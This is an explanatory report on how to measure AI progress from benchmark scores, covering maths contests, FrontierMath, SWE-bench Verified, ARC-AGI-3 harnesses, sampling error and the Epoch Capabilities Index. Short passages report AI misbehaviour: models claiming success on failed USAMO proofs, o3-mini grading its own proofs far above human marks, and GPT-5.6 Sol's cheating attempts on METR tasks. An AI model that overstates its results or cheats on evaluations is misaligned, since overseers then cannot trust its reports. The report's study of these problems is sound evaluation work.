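By late 2025, models had little room left to improve on answer-only contests. GPT-5 scored 95% on the 2025 AIME and 88% on HMMT, where the top 1% of human contestants score about 84% and 67%. GPT-5 was released six months after those contests, so MathArena cannot rule out that it trained on the problems, as it can for older models. The trend is still clear, since models released before the first reasoning model scored below 10% on the same HMMT problems. Balunovic and colleagues expected such contests to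 be saturated as early as 2026. Because an AIME has only 30 questions, small differences between the top models may also be due to chance.

### Olympiad proofs in 2025 and 2026

Petrov and colleagues began testing models on the 2025 USAMO within hours of the problems' release in March. Expert graders marked four attempts by each model. A version of DeepSeek-R1 released two months after the contest had the best average, 12.6 points out of 42. Seven of the 11 models averaged two points or fewer. The models almost always claimed success, whereas human contestants usually know when they have failed to solve a problem. A common mistake was to notice a pattern in small cases and assert that it held in general. The argument for Problem 5 has this gap.

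Four months later, an advanced version of Google's Gemini solved five of the six problems at the IMO, for 35 points. Free Malaysia Today's *Humans beat AI gold-level score at top maths contest* (2025) reports that IMO president Gregor Dolinar confirmed the score. OpenAI also announced a gold-level result. According to Reuters' *Google clinches milestone gold at global math competition* (2025), these were the first AI systems to pass the gold-medal threshold, though five human contestants had full marks.

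The rise from 12.6 to 35 points in four months overstates how quickly models improved. MathArena's judges marked publicly available models on the same Olympiad, and the best, GPT-5, got 16 points, three short of a bronze medal. It could write 32 proofs for each problem and choose the best, and a judge who looked through some of the unselected proofs estimated that scores would otherwise have been below 10%. The 19-point gap between GPT-5 and Google's system therefore reflects different models and methods at about the same date. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* adds that Google's system had already solved comparable problems in May, and that even in March available models had seemed close to solving some of the USAMO problems they failed. If so, ability grew more smoothly than the scores.

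Differences in marking also make Olympiad scores hard to compare. *A brief perspective from an IMO coordinator* describes company representatives walking around the closing party with laptops, asking coordinators, who settle contestants' marks, to mark AI solutions on the spot. Contestants' marks, by contrast, come from confidential marking schemes and discussions among several coordinators. AI judges can be much less accurate. When Petrov and colleagues had models grade the USAMO proofs, o3-mini gave its own solutions 19.5 points, while human graders had given them 0.9.

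Judge models have since become part of the standard procedure. LLM Stats' *USAMO 2026* describes grading by two strong models that follow rubrics written by human experts, with the lower mark counting. It lists a score of 36 out of 42 for MiniMax M3. That is probably a large improvement on the year before, but the graders and problems changed along with the models, so the 23-point difference does not isolate the models' improvement.

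In July 2026, the Chinese companies Huawei and Xiaohongshu announced that their models had earned full marks at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a score no later model can exceed. Xiaohongshu said that its score came from the official judging process, according to The Standard's *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest*. Seven of the 666 human contestants also earned full marks, according to NDTV's *AI Just Solved One Of World's Toughest School Math Test Perfectly*.

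### FrontierMath and its revision

Epoch AI released FrontierMath in November 2024, with funding from OpenAI, because few existing problems were still difficult for models. Mathematicians wrote original problems and kept them unpublished. The 300 problems in Tiers 1 to 3 range from hard undergraduate questions to the kind of exploratory research an early doctoral student does. *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026), partly a memoir by a mathematician who later wrote problems for the benchmark, describes a feeling that it would remain difficult for models for years, but scores rose from about 2% to between 10% and 25% within months.

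Epoch AI then added Tier 4, a set of 50 problems that professors and postdocs designed as short research projects. According to *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 量子位, each contributor spent several weeks on research in their own field and condensed the result into a question that a computer could mark. Epoch AI suggested that AI might not solve some of them for decades.

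A model can run Python code while it works on a problem. It submits a short program that returns the answer and gets one point if the answer is right, none otherwise. *Calabi-Yau at 50* describes the required answer as an exact number of about 20 digits or more, though Epoch AI's rules also allow other mathematical objects. A model couldn't guess such a number, but it can find it without understanding why it is correct, for example by calculating small cases and extrapolating. When Tier 4 came out in July 2025, models had solved three of its problems between them, all by relying on correct but unproved assumptions.

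The best scores since then are as follows:

| System | Version of Tier 4 | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Best model at launch, July 2025 | Original | about 5% |
| GPT-5 Pro | Original | 13% |
| Google's AI co-mathematician, May 2026 | Original | 48% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Revised | 83.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | Revised | 90.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | Revised | 97.6% |

Epoch AI revised FrontierMath because OpenAI found more mistakes in it than OpenAI had expected. Epoch AI used GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 to flag suspect problems, which mathematicians then reviewed. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, the results, published on June 12, 2026, showed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. Epoch AI corrected 123 problems and removed five in Tiers 1 to 3, and corrected 12 and removed seven in Tier 4. Some of the mistakes were in the questions themselves. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath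 Tier 4 (v1, old)* describes an earlier case in which several models correctly answered a public problem as written, but the wording did not match what its author meant.

Such errors had capped scores. If models could not earn the point on any of the 19 faulty problems in Tier 4, a perfect model would have scored only 62% on the original version. The 48% in May was therefore closer to the maximum than it looked. *AI co-mathematician* (2026) reports that score as 23 of the 48 private problems. Removing the seven bad ones could have raised it to 56%. The system also had no limit on how much text it could generate, whereas Epoch AI's usual harness stops a model at a million tokens (fragments of words).

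Even so, the revision can explain only part of the rise from 5% to 97.6%. The best model at launch solved two or three problems. If it had found the right answer to all 12 problems Epoch AI later corrected, which is very unlikely, it would still have scored only about 37% on the revised set.

OpenAI's access to some of the problems and solutions is another possible source of error, but the available evidence suggests that it has not mattered much. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that OpenAI had seen 28 of the 48 private problems in the original set. Over two runs, GPT-5 Pro solved five of the 20 problems that OpenAI had not seen (25%) and three of the 28 that it had (11%). This is the opposite of what cheating would produce, although eight solutions are too few to prove much. Claude Fable 5 also scored 90.2%, and Anthropic has no such access.

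GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%, solving 40 of the 41 remaining private problems. It also solved the one problem that no earlier model had solved. Jay Pantone, the mathematician who wrote that problem, said that AI had previously looked for numerical shortcuts, but that Astra's solution was quite close to his own. Epoch AI declared Tier 4 saturated 14 months after its release.

### What a contest problem leaves out

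Whoever sets a contest problem has already done part of a mathematician's work by choosing a question worth asking, stating it precisely and checking that it has a solution. An Olympiad contestant also knows that the solution is short and needs no advanced theory. A mathematician working on an open problem may spend months trying to prove a statement that turns out to be false, and part of the skill is knowing when to drop a question or replace it with a better one.

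FrontierMath's Tier 4 problems are harder than Olympiad problems but give a model much of the same help, because the model receives a good question that each author spent part of several weeks finding. The format also doesn't test whether a model can build new theory, meaning definitions and general results that make a whole family of problems easier. According to Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026), even the most impressive AI results in mathematics had consisted of applying known techniques as of July 2026.

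The First Proof project, run by a group of mathematicians, is closer to research because it requires full proofs. In October 2026, it gave five AI systems 24 hours to solve ten research problems without human help, and 30 experts graded the proofs (First Proof, 2026). GPT-6 Astra solved seven problems for $36, and ProofCouncil, a harness built on Astra, solved nine for $1,888. Each had solved two fewer in the previous round. An entrant built on a model with freely downloadable weights solved none.

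First Proof's organisers chose problems that they knew had solutions of at most 12 pages, so even this test leaves out the longest kinds of work. The models' strengths also fit Epoch AI's description. Scientific American's *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet* reports that in an earlier round, the models were especially good at finding obscure references and patiently trying standard techniques in new places. These strengths are an advantage in research, but human contestants can't show them in a timed contest without a library.

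### The research results of 2026

AI settled several famous open problems in 2026. In May, an OpenAI model disproved the unit distance conjecture. Paul Erdős had proposed in 1946 that the maximum number of pairs exactly one unit apart among *n* points in a plane grows barely faster than *n*. Quanta Magazine calls the result the first historically significant proof by an AI model. The proof used ideas from a distant branch of mathematics, and within days other important problems had been solved with related techniques.

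In July, the mathematician Levent Alpöge presented a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, found with Claude Fable 5. The conjecture stated that a map defined by polynomials has a polynomial inverse whenever its Jacobian determinant, which measures how much the map stretches volume near each point, is the same nonzero number everywhere. The counterexample shows this is false in three dimensions.

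On August 1, OpenAI announced that Astra, which it had not yet released, had produced ten more results in mathematics and theoretical computer science. Quanta Magazine reports that they included solutions to three more problems posed by Erdős. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), the results came with proofs in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of an argument.

A saturated contest cannot measure further improvement. A model that can only just solve all six Olympiad problems already gets the maximum of 42 points, so a model that can also refute a famous conjecture cannot score higher. On Tier 4, any successor to GPT-6 Astra can gain at most one problem. A plot of the best Olympiad score would be flat after July 2026, which readers could easily mistake for the end of progress in mathematics. Epoch AI's mathematics index combines tests, and Lee's *GPT-6 Astra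 leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports that the model set a record of 170 on it. Combining tests helps only if some of them are still hard.

A list of famous results does not measure the pace of progress. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) discusses objections that the mathematician Terence Tao raised in a lecture that year. Companies announce successes but not failures, so outsiders don't know the success rate. Companies also often leave out the cost and the number of attempts, and it is unclear how much human experts helped or how much of a solution was already in the literature. For example, according to SiliconANGLE, an OpenAI vice president claimed in October 2025 that GPT-5 had solved ten unsolved Erdős problems. GPT-5 had found solutions that mathematicians had already published.

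### What open-problem benchmarks measure

An open-problem benchmark is a list of unsolved problems, fixed in advance, with a way to check solutions. It measures the share of the list a model can solve, whereas companies' announcements report solved problems without saying out of how many. Nobody can have leaked the answers, because none are known when the list is fixed.

Epoch AI runs two such benchmarks. FrontierMath: Open Problems, which had 50 problems in July 2026, contains questions whose solutions a custom program can check. One was to find a Hadamard matrix of order 668, a 668-by-668 grid of 1s and −1s in which any two rows match in exactly half their positions. Such a matrix is extremely hard to find but easy to check. Epoch AI provisionally counts this problem as solved by AI, after a team of three people and Claude reported a solution in August.

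Deciding what counts has been difficult. The changelog of Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* describes the solution of another problem, about a symmetry group called M₂₃. One of the mathematicians involved said it would be practically impossible to separate the human reasoning from the AI's. Epoch AI at first credited the solution to humans, and in September it introduced a "human + AI" label for joint work in which AI was instrumental. It has also removed problems after AI solved them because they no longer seemed notable enough. One was the first problem on the list that AI solved, a 2019 conjecture whose co-author had expected a solution to be publishable in a specialist journal, according to Epoch AI's *First AI solution on FrontierMath*. These removals may be fair, but people tend to think less of a problem once a machine has solved it. If that affects which problems stay on the list, the benchmark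 will understate progress.

FrontierMath Erdős tests models on 68 of Paul Erdős's unsolved problems. Thomas Bloom, who maintains a catalogue of Erdős's problems, picked those that seemed most interesting and difficult from the 652 still open in August 2026. A model must write a complete proof or disproof in Lean, with one attempt per problem, a budget of $300 and 72 hours. In the first results, published in Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), GPT-6 Astra solved two problems (3%) and four other models solved none.

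Claude Fable 5 was one of those four, although it had been used to find the counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture weeks earlier. A model that scores zero on this benchmark may therefore still be capable of important research, even though it solved none of these particular problems alone, in one attempt, for $300. The benchmark also can't rank the four models that scored zero or show how quickly they were improving, the same problem that a saturated benchmark has at the top of the scale.

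Requiring proofs in Lean lowers scores further. OpenAI's proof about unit distances was 18 pages long, but a Lean version took 1.2 million lines, mainly because it had to prove from scratch a deep result that the paper could cite. Lean also cannot check whether the formal statement means the same as the original problem, so a mathematician has to do that.

GPT-6 Astra did slightly better in further trials with larger budgets and more attempts, solving five of the 68 problems at least once. The successful attempts cost between $47 and $1,384 each, but all the attempts together cost over $220,000, or about $44,000 per problem solved. Most of that money went to problems Astra never solved. Reporting only the successful attempts would make this kind of research look far cheaper than it was.

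Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) records that people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems, or 25%, by October 29. Many of the solutions came from a single OpenAI release of more than 700 proofs. The 25% is compatible with the 3% because it counts solutions by anyone, with any amount of money and help. It is the better guide to how fast open problems are being solved, but only the 3% comes from a test that Epoch AI can repeat under the same conditions with the next model.

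## Checking whether a difference between two scores is real

On the Erdős problems, GPT-6 Astra solved two and Claude Fable 5 solved none, but that lead could easily be luck. If the models were equally good, so that each solved problem was equally likely to go to either, one of them would get both half the time. A gap between two scores can also come from faulty questions, differences in how testers ran the models, or one model having seen the questions in training. Luck is the easiest of these to check, because a rough estimate needs only the score and the number of questions.

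### Sampling error

A benchmark's questions are a sample of all the questions its designers might have used. Suppose a model would answer a share *p* of such questions correctly. Its result on any one question is 1 with probability *p* and 0 otherwise. The average result is *p*, and the variance (the average squared distance from that average) is

*p*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *p*)*p*² = *p*(1 − *p*).

The variances of independent results add up, so the number of correct answers out of *n* has variance *np*(1 − *p*). Dividing that number by *n* to get the score divides the variance by *n*². The standard error is the square root of the result:

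SE = √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*).

A model that scores 90% on the 30 questions of one year's AIME has a standard error of about 5.5 percentage points. A score usually falls within two standard errors of the true value, so the true value is probably between about 79% and nearly 100%. Halving the standard error requires four times as many questions. The usual formula for the standard error is unreliable for scores near 0% or 100%. For example, it gives a standard error of zero for a perfect score, even though a model that answers all 30 questions correctly could still get others wrong.

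For GDPval's 220 tasks, Claude Opus 4.1's score of 47.6% has a standard error of at most 3.4 points. Patwardhan and colleagues collected nine gradings per task, 1,980 in all, and using *n* = 1,980 would give only 1.1 points. That would be right if the gradings were independent, but they aren't. If a task needs a kind of spreadsheet that the model can't produce, all nine gradings will probably go against it. With *m* gradings per task and a correlation of *ρ* between gradings of the same task, the standard error is

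SE = √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* × (1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*)/*m*).

This gives 1.1 points if *ρ* is 0, 2.5 points if it is 0.5, and 3.4 points if it is 1, in which case the extra gradings add no information. Without an estimate of *ρ*, 3.4 is the safe figure. Repeated attempts at the same contest problems, such as MathArena's four, have the same limitation. They average out a model's inconsistency but not the luck of which problems came up.

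The standard error of the difference between two independent scores is √(SE₁² + SE₂²). This is usually too pessimistic for two models that answered the same questions, because hard questions lower both scores and easy ones raise both, and that part of the luck cancels out. Take a made-up benchmark of 200 questions on which model A scores 75% and model B 68%. Treated as independent, the scores differ by 7 points with a standard error of 4.5, which could well be chance. Now suppose the question-by-question results are as follows:

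| | B right | B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A right | 130 | 20 |
| A wrong | 6 | 44 |

Only the 26 questions on which the models differ say anything about which is better. If *b* is the number that only A got right and *c* the number that only B got right, the standard error of the difference is

√(*b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)²/*n*) / *n*,

which is 2.5 points here. The gap is now 2.8 standard errors. If the models were equally good, a split as uneven as 20 to 6 would occur only about 1% of the time. A paired comparison like this one is the remedy for many doubtful gaps, but it requires developers to publish results for each question as well as the total.

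The frontier score needs extra caution because the highest of many scores is usually inflated by luck. If ten equally good models each had an independent standard error of 3.4 points, the top score would on average be about 5 points too high. The effect is smaller when all ten models answer the same questions. This bias doesn't create a trend by itself, but the frontier may appear to rise faster in a year when more companies publish scores.

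### Faulty questions

If 5% of a benchmark's answer keys are wrong, a model that answers every question correctly will score 95%. A score near 95% may mean that the model has nothing left to improve, and a gap between 94% and 95% means very little. A score well above 95% is suspicious because the model must have matched some of the wrong keys, either by making the same mistakes as the people who wrote them or by memorising the answers.

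Wrong answer keys also hide progress before scores reach the ceiling. When a model improves from 90% to 93%, its measured failure rate falls by less than a third, from 10% to 7%. But 5 percentage points of each failure rate come from questions where correct answers are marked wrong, so the model's real failure rate falls by more than half, from 5% to 2%.

When a benchmark contains faulty questions, scores usually level off short of 100% and different models keep failing the same questions. The remedy is to have experts examine those questions, correct or remove the bad ones, and rescore every model. OpenAI took the first step, the expert review, for SWE-bench Verified, which was long the standard test of AI coding.

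The original SWE-bench, from 2023, consists of problems that programmers had already fixed in 12 open-source Python projects. A model receives a description of the problem and the code from before the fix, and has to change the code. Hidden tests check that the change solves the problem and breaks nothing else. Some tests rejected correct solutions, so OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 of the problems, with three engineers on each, and published the 500 it kept as SWE-bench Verified in August 2024.

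By early 2026, progress on it seemed to have slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of the 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each one. They found serious faults in 59.4% of them:

- In 35.5%, the tests demanded a particular implementation. One test looks for a function called "get_annotation", a name that the problem description never mentions, so a correct solution that uses another name fails.
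- In 18.8%, the tests checked for things the description left out. One task came from a change that fixed three bugs, but described only one of them.
- The other 5.1% had miscellaneous faults.

That makes about 82 faulty problems, or 16% of the benchmark. If no legitimate solution could pass any of them, the ceiling would be about 84%, only three points above the best score. This figure is rough, because some of the problems counted as faulty may just be very difficult, and OpenAI did not audit the 362 that o3 solved reliably. Still, with a ceiling this low, the levelling off is poor evidence that models had stopped getting better at coding.

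GPT-5.2 nevertheless solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, from the Django project, the tests require a parameter, "edit_only", that the description does not ask for. GPT-5.2's reasoning included the fact that Django added this parameter around version 4.1, a later change that the model had apparently learned about in training. The 31 problems are worth 6.2 points, slightly more than the rise in the best score over the previous six months, although earlier models may have solved some of them too.

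OpenAI then had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about every task, trying different prompts over 15 turns. GPT-5 had access to the solutions, so another model checked that its prompts did not reveal too much. All three models could reproduce parts of some tasks or their solutions. Gemini could give details of the problem and the exact fix from a task's ID alone. These results show that the models were trained on some of the material, but not how many points this added to their scores.

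OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores in February 2026 and advised other developers to do the same. It recommended SWE-bench Pro, where the same method found fewer and milder cases of contamination and no model recited a complete fix word for word. Large gains during SWE-bench Verified's first year are still decent evidence of progress, because its faulty tests mostly hold scores down. A difference of a few points between scores around 80% isn't decent evidence of progress. Passing the tests is also easier than writing code that a project's maintainers would accept.

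### Harness, reasoning effort and cost

ARC-AGI-3, which the ARC Prize Foundation launched in March 2026, shows how much a harness can matter. The benchmark is a set of simple puzzle games without instructions. On each turn the model receives a 64-by-64 grid of coloured cells and a list of legal actions, and it has to discover the rules and the goal by playing. The score depends on how many actions the model needs compared with people playing for the first time. A score of 100% means the model completed every level at least as efficiently as the median person who finished it.

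*ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with a "provider adapter" and 70.3% with the standard harness. The standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. The adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one turn to the next, and summarises the conversation when it gets too long.

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains why the test harness made such a difference to GPT-5.6 Sol's score. The official harness discarded the model's reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each turn. It also deleted the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old messages instead of deleting them, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it generated a sixth as much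 text.

The scores below are for games that ARC Prize has not made public.

| Model | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | – |

Claude Fable 5.2 is ahead of GPT-6.2 Astra on the standard harness, which is better for comparing different companies' models under identical conditions. The adapter is the better test of what a model can do with the features its developer built for it, and GPT-6.2 Astra's score of 100% with it shows that AI can now master these games.

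Measuring progress requires using the same harness at both dates. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, the most widely shared comparison, between GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% and GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, used scores from different harnesses. On the standard harness the gain was 55 points, not 92, though that is still very large. Adapter scores understate GPT-6.2 Astra's improvement on GPT-6 Astra, which was 7.6 points on the standard harness but could be at most 0.1 points with the adapter.

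Reasoning effort can matter as much as the harness. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports scores from 17.5% at low effort to 62.7% at maximum effort on the standard harness. More effort did not always help, since the model scored 35.2% with no reasoning. With the adapter, the model scored between 96.7% and 99.9% at every setting. Comparing two models at different effort settings could therefore skew the result by tens of points on the standard harness, but by almost nothing with the adapter.

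Extra computation can raise a score, so testers should also report the cost per task. At the end of 2025, the winner of a competition on the earlier ARC-AGI-2 scored 24% at $0.20 per task, while ARC Prize listed Claude Opus 4.5 at 37.6% for $2.20, eleven times as much. More recently, *Pham_Truong_Dat's Shortform* (ptd, 2026) gives results on Artificial Analysis's general index of 64.6 for Claude Fable at $26.54 and 62.1 for GPT-6.2 Astra at $4. Astra scored nearly as high for less than a sixth of the price. A higher price does not always mean a higher score. GPT-6 Astra's best run with the adapter cost about $19,000, less than the $26,000 for its best run on the standard harness.

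It is harder to say how much help from a harness is fair. François Chollet, who co-founded ARC Prize, accepts general-purpose settings available to every customer but rejects harnesses built for the benchmark, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. He would let companies use different settings "as long as the settings and the cost are clearly reported".

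An elaborate harness can raise an existing model's score enough to make it look like a new generation. NVIDIA (2026) reports that its agent system raised Claude Opus 5 from 30% to 100% on ARC-AGI-3. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues describe a harness in which a model writes each game's rules as a program, tests the program against what happens, and uses it to plan. They ran Claude Opus 4.8 first, reran any game that scored below 80 with the stronger Claude Fable 5, and kept the higher score. The resulting 99% therefore doesn't measure either model alone, and keeping the better of two attempts raises scores by itself.

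### Contamination and training for the test

Sometimes contamination is obvious, as when models reproduced SWE-bench solutions from memory or used names that appeared only in the hidden tests. More often the only sign is a score higher than the model's ability justifies. Testers can check for this with new, private or altered questions.

If a model scores much lower on questions written after its training ended than on older ones, even after the tester adjusts for difficulty, this suggests that the model memorised some of the older questions. MathArena used human contestants' results to make this adjustment.

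Private questions allow a similar comparison at a single date. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public ARC-AGI-3 games and 7.8% on the unpublished ones in the official harness. The public games may be easier, so this gap doesn't prove contamination. A gap that is much wider for one model than for others is a better sign of it. If most models scored five points higher on the public questions and one scored 20 points higher, that model would deserve a closer look. Private questions become less secure with use, since testers normally have to send them to the developer's servers.

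Testers can alter an old question so that the method stays the same but the answer changes. For example, the AIME version of the Olympiad problem about binomial coefficients had the answer 49, the number of even values of *k* below 100. Replacing 100 with 200 changes the answer to 99 without making the problem harder. A model that can apply the rule will get both versions right, while one that has memorised the answer may still answer 49. The paired comparison is useful here too, with each question's original and altered versions forming a pair.

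None of these methods detects training aimed at the test. A developer can train a model on thousands of questions in the style of a benchmark without using any of the real ones, and the model will do better even on fresh and private questions in that style. Some of that gain is real, since a model trained on spreadsheet tasks may well be better at spreadsheets. The warning sign is a large gain on one benchmark with little or none on others meant to measure the same ability. The best check is a benchmark with a different format that the developer had no particular reason to prepare for.

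A model can also pass a test by cheating. METR (2026) estimated GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon at 11.3 hours when it counted cheating attempts as failures and at more than 270 hours when it counted them as successes. Leaving those attempts out gave 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR did not consider any of these estimates a robust measurement. Two models' scores are comparable only if the testers looked for cheating in both and treated it the same way.

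### A worked comparison: GPT-5.2 and its predecessors

OpenAI released GPT-5.2 in December 2025, four months after GPT-5, with GPT-5.1 in between. Its headline results included a rise on the 2025 AIME and a much larger rise on GDPval.

On the AIME, GPT-5.1 scored 94% and GPT-5.2 scored 100%, according to The Day After AI's *OpenAI Launches GPT-5.2*. The difference is less than two questions out of 30. Even if GPT-5.2 solved two questions that GPT-5.1 missed and matched it on the rest, two equally good models that differed on two questions would produce that result one time in four. Faulty questions are probably not a problem, because a model is unlikely to score 100% against an answer key with errors unless it has memorised the key. The harness is unlikely to explain the gap either, since OpenAI reported both scores in the same table. Contamination is harder to rule out, because the contest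 was ten months old and its answers were online. The scores show that GPT-5.2 was very good at this kind of problem, but they are weak evidence that it was better than GPT-5.1.

Fortune (2025) reports that GPT-5 matched or beat the human expert on GDPval 38.8% of the time and GPT-5.2 did so 70.9% of the time. The standard errors of these scores are at most 3.3 and 3.1 percentage points. The difference is 32 points, with a standard error of about 4.5 even without pairing the results by task, so sampling error can't explain it.

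Faulty tasks are not a plausible explanation either, because about 70 of the 220 would have to favour GPT-5.2 by mistake. The treatment of ties matters more, because the headline rise of 32 points counts ties as successes. GPT-5.2 won outright on 50% of tasks and tied on 21%. If GPT-5 had no ties, the rise in outright wins could be as small as 11 points, though it was probably larger.

Differences in the harness or reasoning effort may account for some of the gain, since a better prompt alone earlier added five points to GPT-5's score. A fair comparison would use the same prompt and tools for both models and report the cost of each.

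OpenAI had also published the 220 tasks before it released GPT-5.2, and it had a reason to improve its models at the kind of work its own benchmark measures. Over roughly the same months, Anthropic's best score rose 12 points, from 47.6% (Claude Opus 4.1) to 59.6% (Claude Opus 4.5), compared with OpenAI's gain of 32 points. OpenAI may have gained more because it trained for the test, or because GPT-5 had more formatting errors that were easy to fix.

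GPT-5.2 was almost certainly better than GPT-5 at GDPval's tasks, but the model itself probably improved by less than 32 points. OpenAI could test one possible reason, exposure to the public tasks, by comparing the two models on the 1,100 tasks it has kept private. If it did not train on the private tasks and GPT-5.2's lead was just as large on them, exposure could not be the reason.

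## Why percentages mislead about pace, and which scales are used instead

A gain of three percentage points can reflect a small improvement in the middle of a benchmark's score range and a large one near the top. No score can exceed 100%, so models that keep improving at the same pace must eventually gain fewer points each time, which looks like a slowdown on a chart.

### Steady progress on an S-shaped curve

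Suppose that ability rises by one unit every half-year and that scores follow the logistic function, a standard S-shaped curve:

σ(*x*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*x*)).

Here e is about 2.718, and *x* is the model's ability minus the benchmark's difficulty. If the first model is two units below the benchmark's difficulty, the scores are as follows:

| Month | *x* | Score | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
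| 0 | −2 | 12% | – |
| 6 | −1 | 27% | 15 |
| 12 | 0 | 50% | 23 |
| 18 | 1 | 73% | 23 |
| 24 | 2 | 88% | 15 |
| 30 | 3 | 95% | 7 |
| 36 | 4 | 98% | 3 |

Although ability rises at a constant pace throughout, the score gains grow during the first year and shrink from 15 points to 3 over the last 18 months, so looking at either period alone would mislead about the pace.

Taking the logarithm of the odds, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), turns a score *p* back into *x*. Scores of 88%, 95% and 98% have log-odds of about 2, 3 and 4, so the steps are equal again. Failure rates are a quicker check. They fall from 12% to 5% to 2%, by about 60% each time, which doesn't look like a slowdown.

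On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge published in 2020, GPT-3 scored 43.9%, GPT-4 86.4%, GPT-4o 88.7% and GPT-4.1 90.2%, according to the newsletter Understanding AI. The last two gains were only 2.3 and 1.5 points. However, guessing earns 25%, and about 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so the usable range runs from 25% to about 93.5%. Within that range, the log-odds of a score *s* are ln((*s* − 25)/(93.5 − *s*)). On this scale the last two gains are almost equal, at 0.43 and 0.40 units.

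This correction is sensitive to the exact ceiling. With a ceiling of 100%, the two gains would be 0.22 and 0.17 units, a slight slowdown, but with a ceiling of 92%, they would be 0.57 and 0.63, a slight acceleration. When scores are this close to the ceiling, only a harder test can show whether progress slowed.

A study by Akhtar and colleagues found that many benchmarks are saturated. Epoch AI finds that benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, so a single benchmark rarely lasts long enough to compare the pace of progress in two periods.

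### The item response formula

Exam boards have a similar problem when students sit papers of different difficulty. Their solution, item response theory, estimates the ability of the students and the difficulty of the questions on one scale. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes how the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) applies this to AI, treating each benchmark as if it were one exam question. A model's expected score is

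*p* = σ(*a*(*C* − *D*)),

where σ is the logistic function and

- *C* is the model's capability, which is its ECI score;
- *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, the capability at which a model should score 50%;
- *a* is the benchmark's slope, which determines how sharply scores rise as capability passes *D*.

The slope makes a large difference. Epoch AI compares WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, with ARC-AGI, the first of the ARC puzzle benchmarks. Both have a difficulty of 145.4.

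| | WeirdML (slope 0.08) | ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| Expected score at ECI 140 | 39% | 25% |
| Expected score at ECI 145 | 49% | 48% |
| Expected score at ECI 150 | 59% | 72% |
| ECI points needed to go from 20% to 80% | about 35 | about 13 |

A model whose capability score rises from 140 to 150 should gain 20 percentage points on WeirdML and 47 on ARC-AGI. By the same formula, a rise from 160 to 170 would add about 11 points on WeirdML and only 4 on ARC-AGI. Someone following ARC-AGI would conclude that progress had almost stopped, although capability had risen by ten units both times.

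### How the ECI compares models that took different tests

Two models that share no test can still be compared through a third model. Take two made-up tests, both with a slope of 1:

| | Easy test | Hard test |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 50% | – |
| Model B | 88% | 27% |
| Model C | – | 73% |

A is level with the easy test's difficulty, and B is two units above it. B is one unit below the hard test's difficulty, so the hard test is three units harder than the easy one. C is one unit above the hard test's difficulty, so it is four units above A. The formula predicts that C would score 98% on the easy test and A would score 5% on the hard one.

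In practice the slopes are unknown and the scores are noisy, so Epoch AI estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together, choosing the values that best reproduce the scores. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, the paper behind the index, used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. These cover about a fifth of the possible combinations, and the rest must be inferred from the formula. By June 2026 the index combined 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*.

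Epoch AI has since switched to a Bayesian model, which produces a range of plausible values for each quantity instead of a single best one. Barry writes in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* that the switch was made because this gives better-justified estimates of uncertainty. A model now needs at least four scores between 10% and 90% to get an ECI, since scores near 0% or 100% give little information about how capable it is. The fit doesn't use release dates or computing power, so any trend over time comes from the scores.

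The formula does not determine the scale's zero point or the size of its unit. Its predictions would be the same if we added 100 to every capability and difficulty, or doubled them all and halved the slopes. Epoch AI therefore sets the scale by convention, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. The original paper placed them at 1.81 and 2.65. A model with an ECI of 150 is therefore not 15% more capable than one at 130, just as 23°C is not 15% hotter than 20°C.

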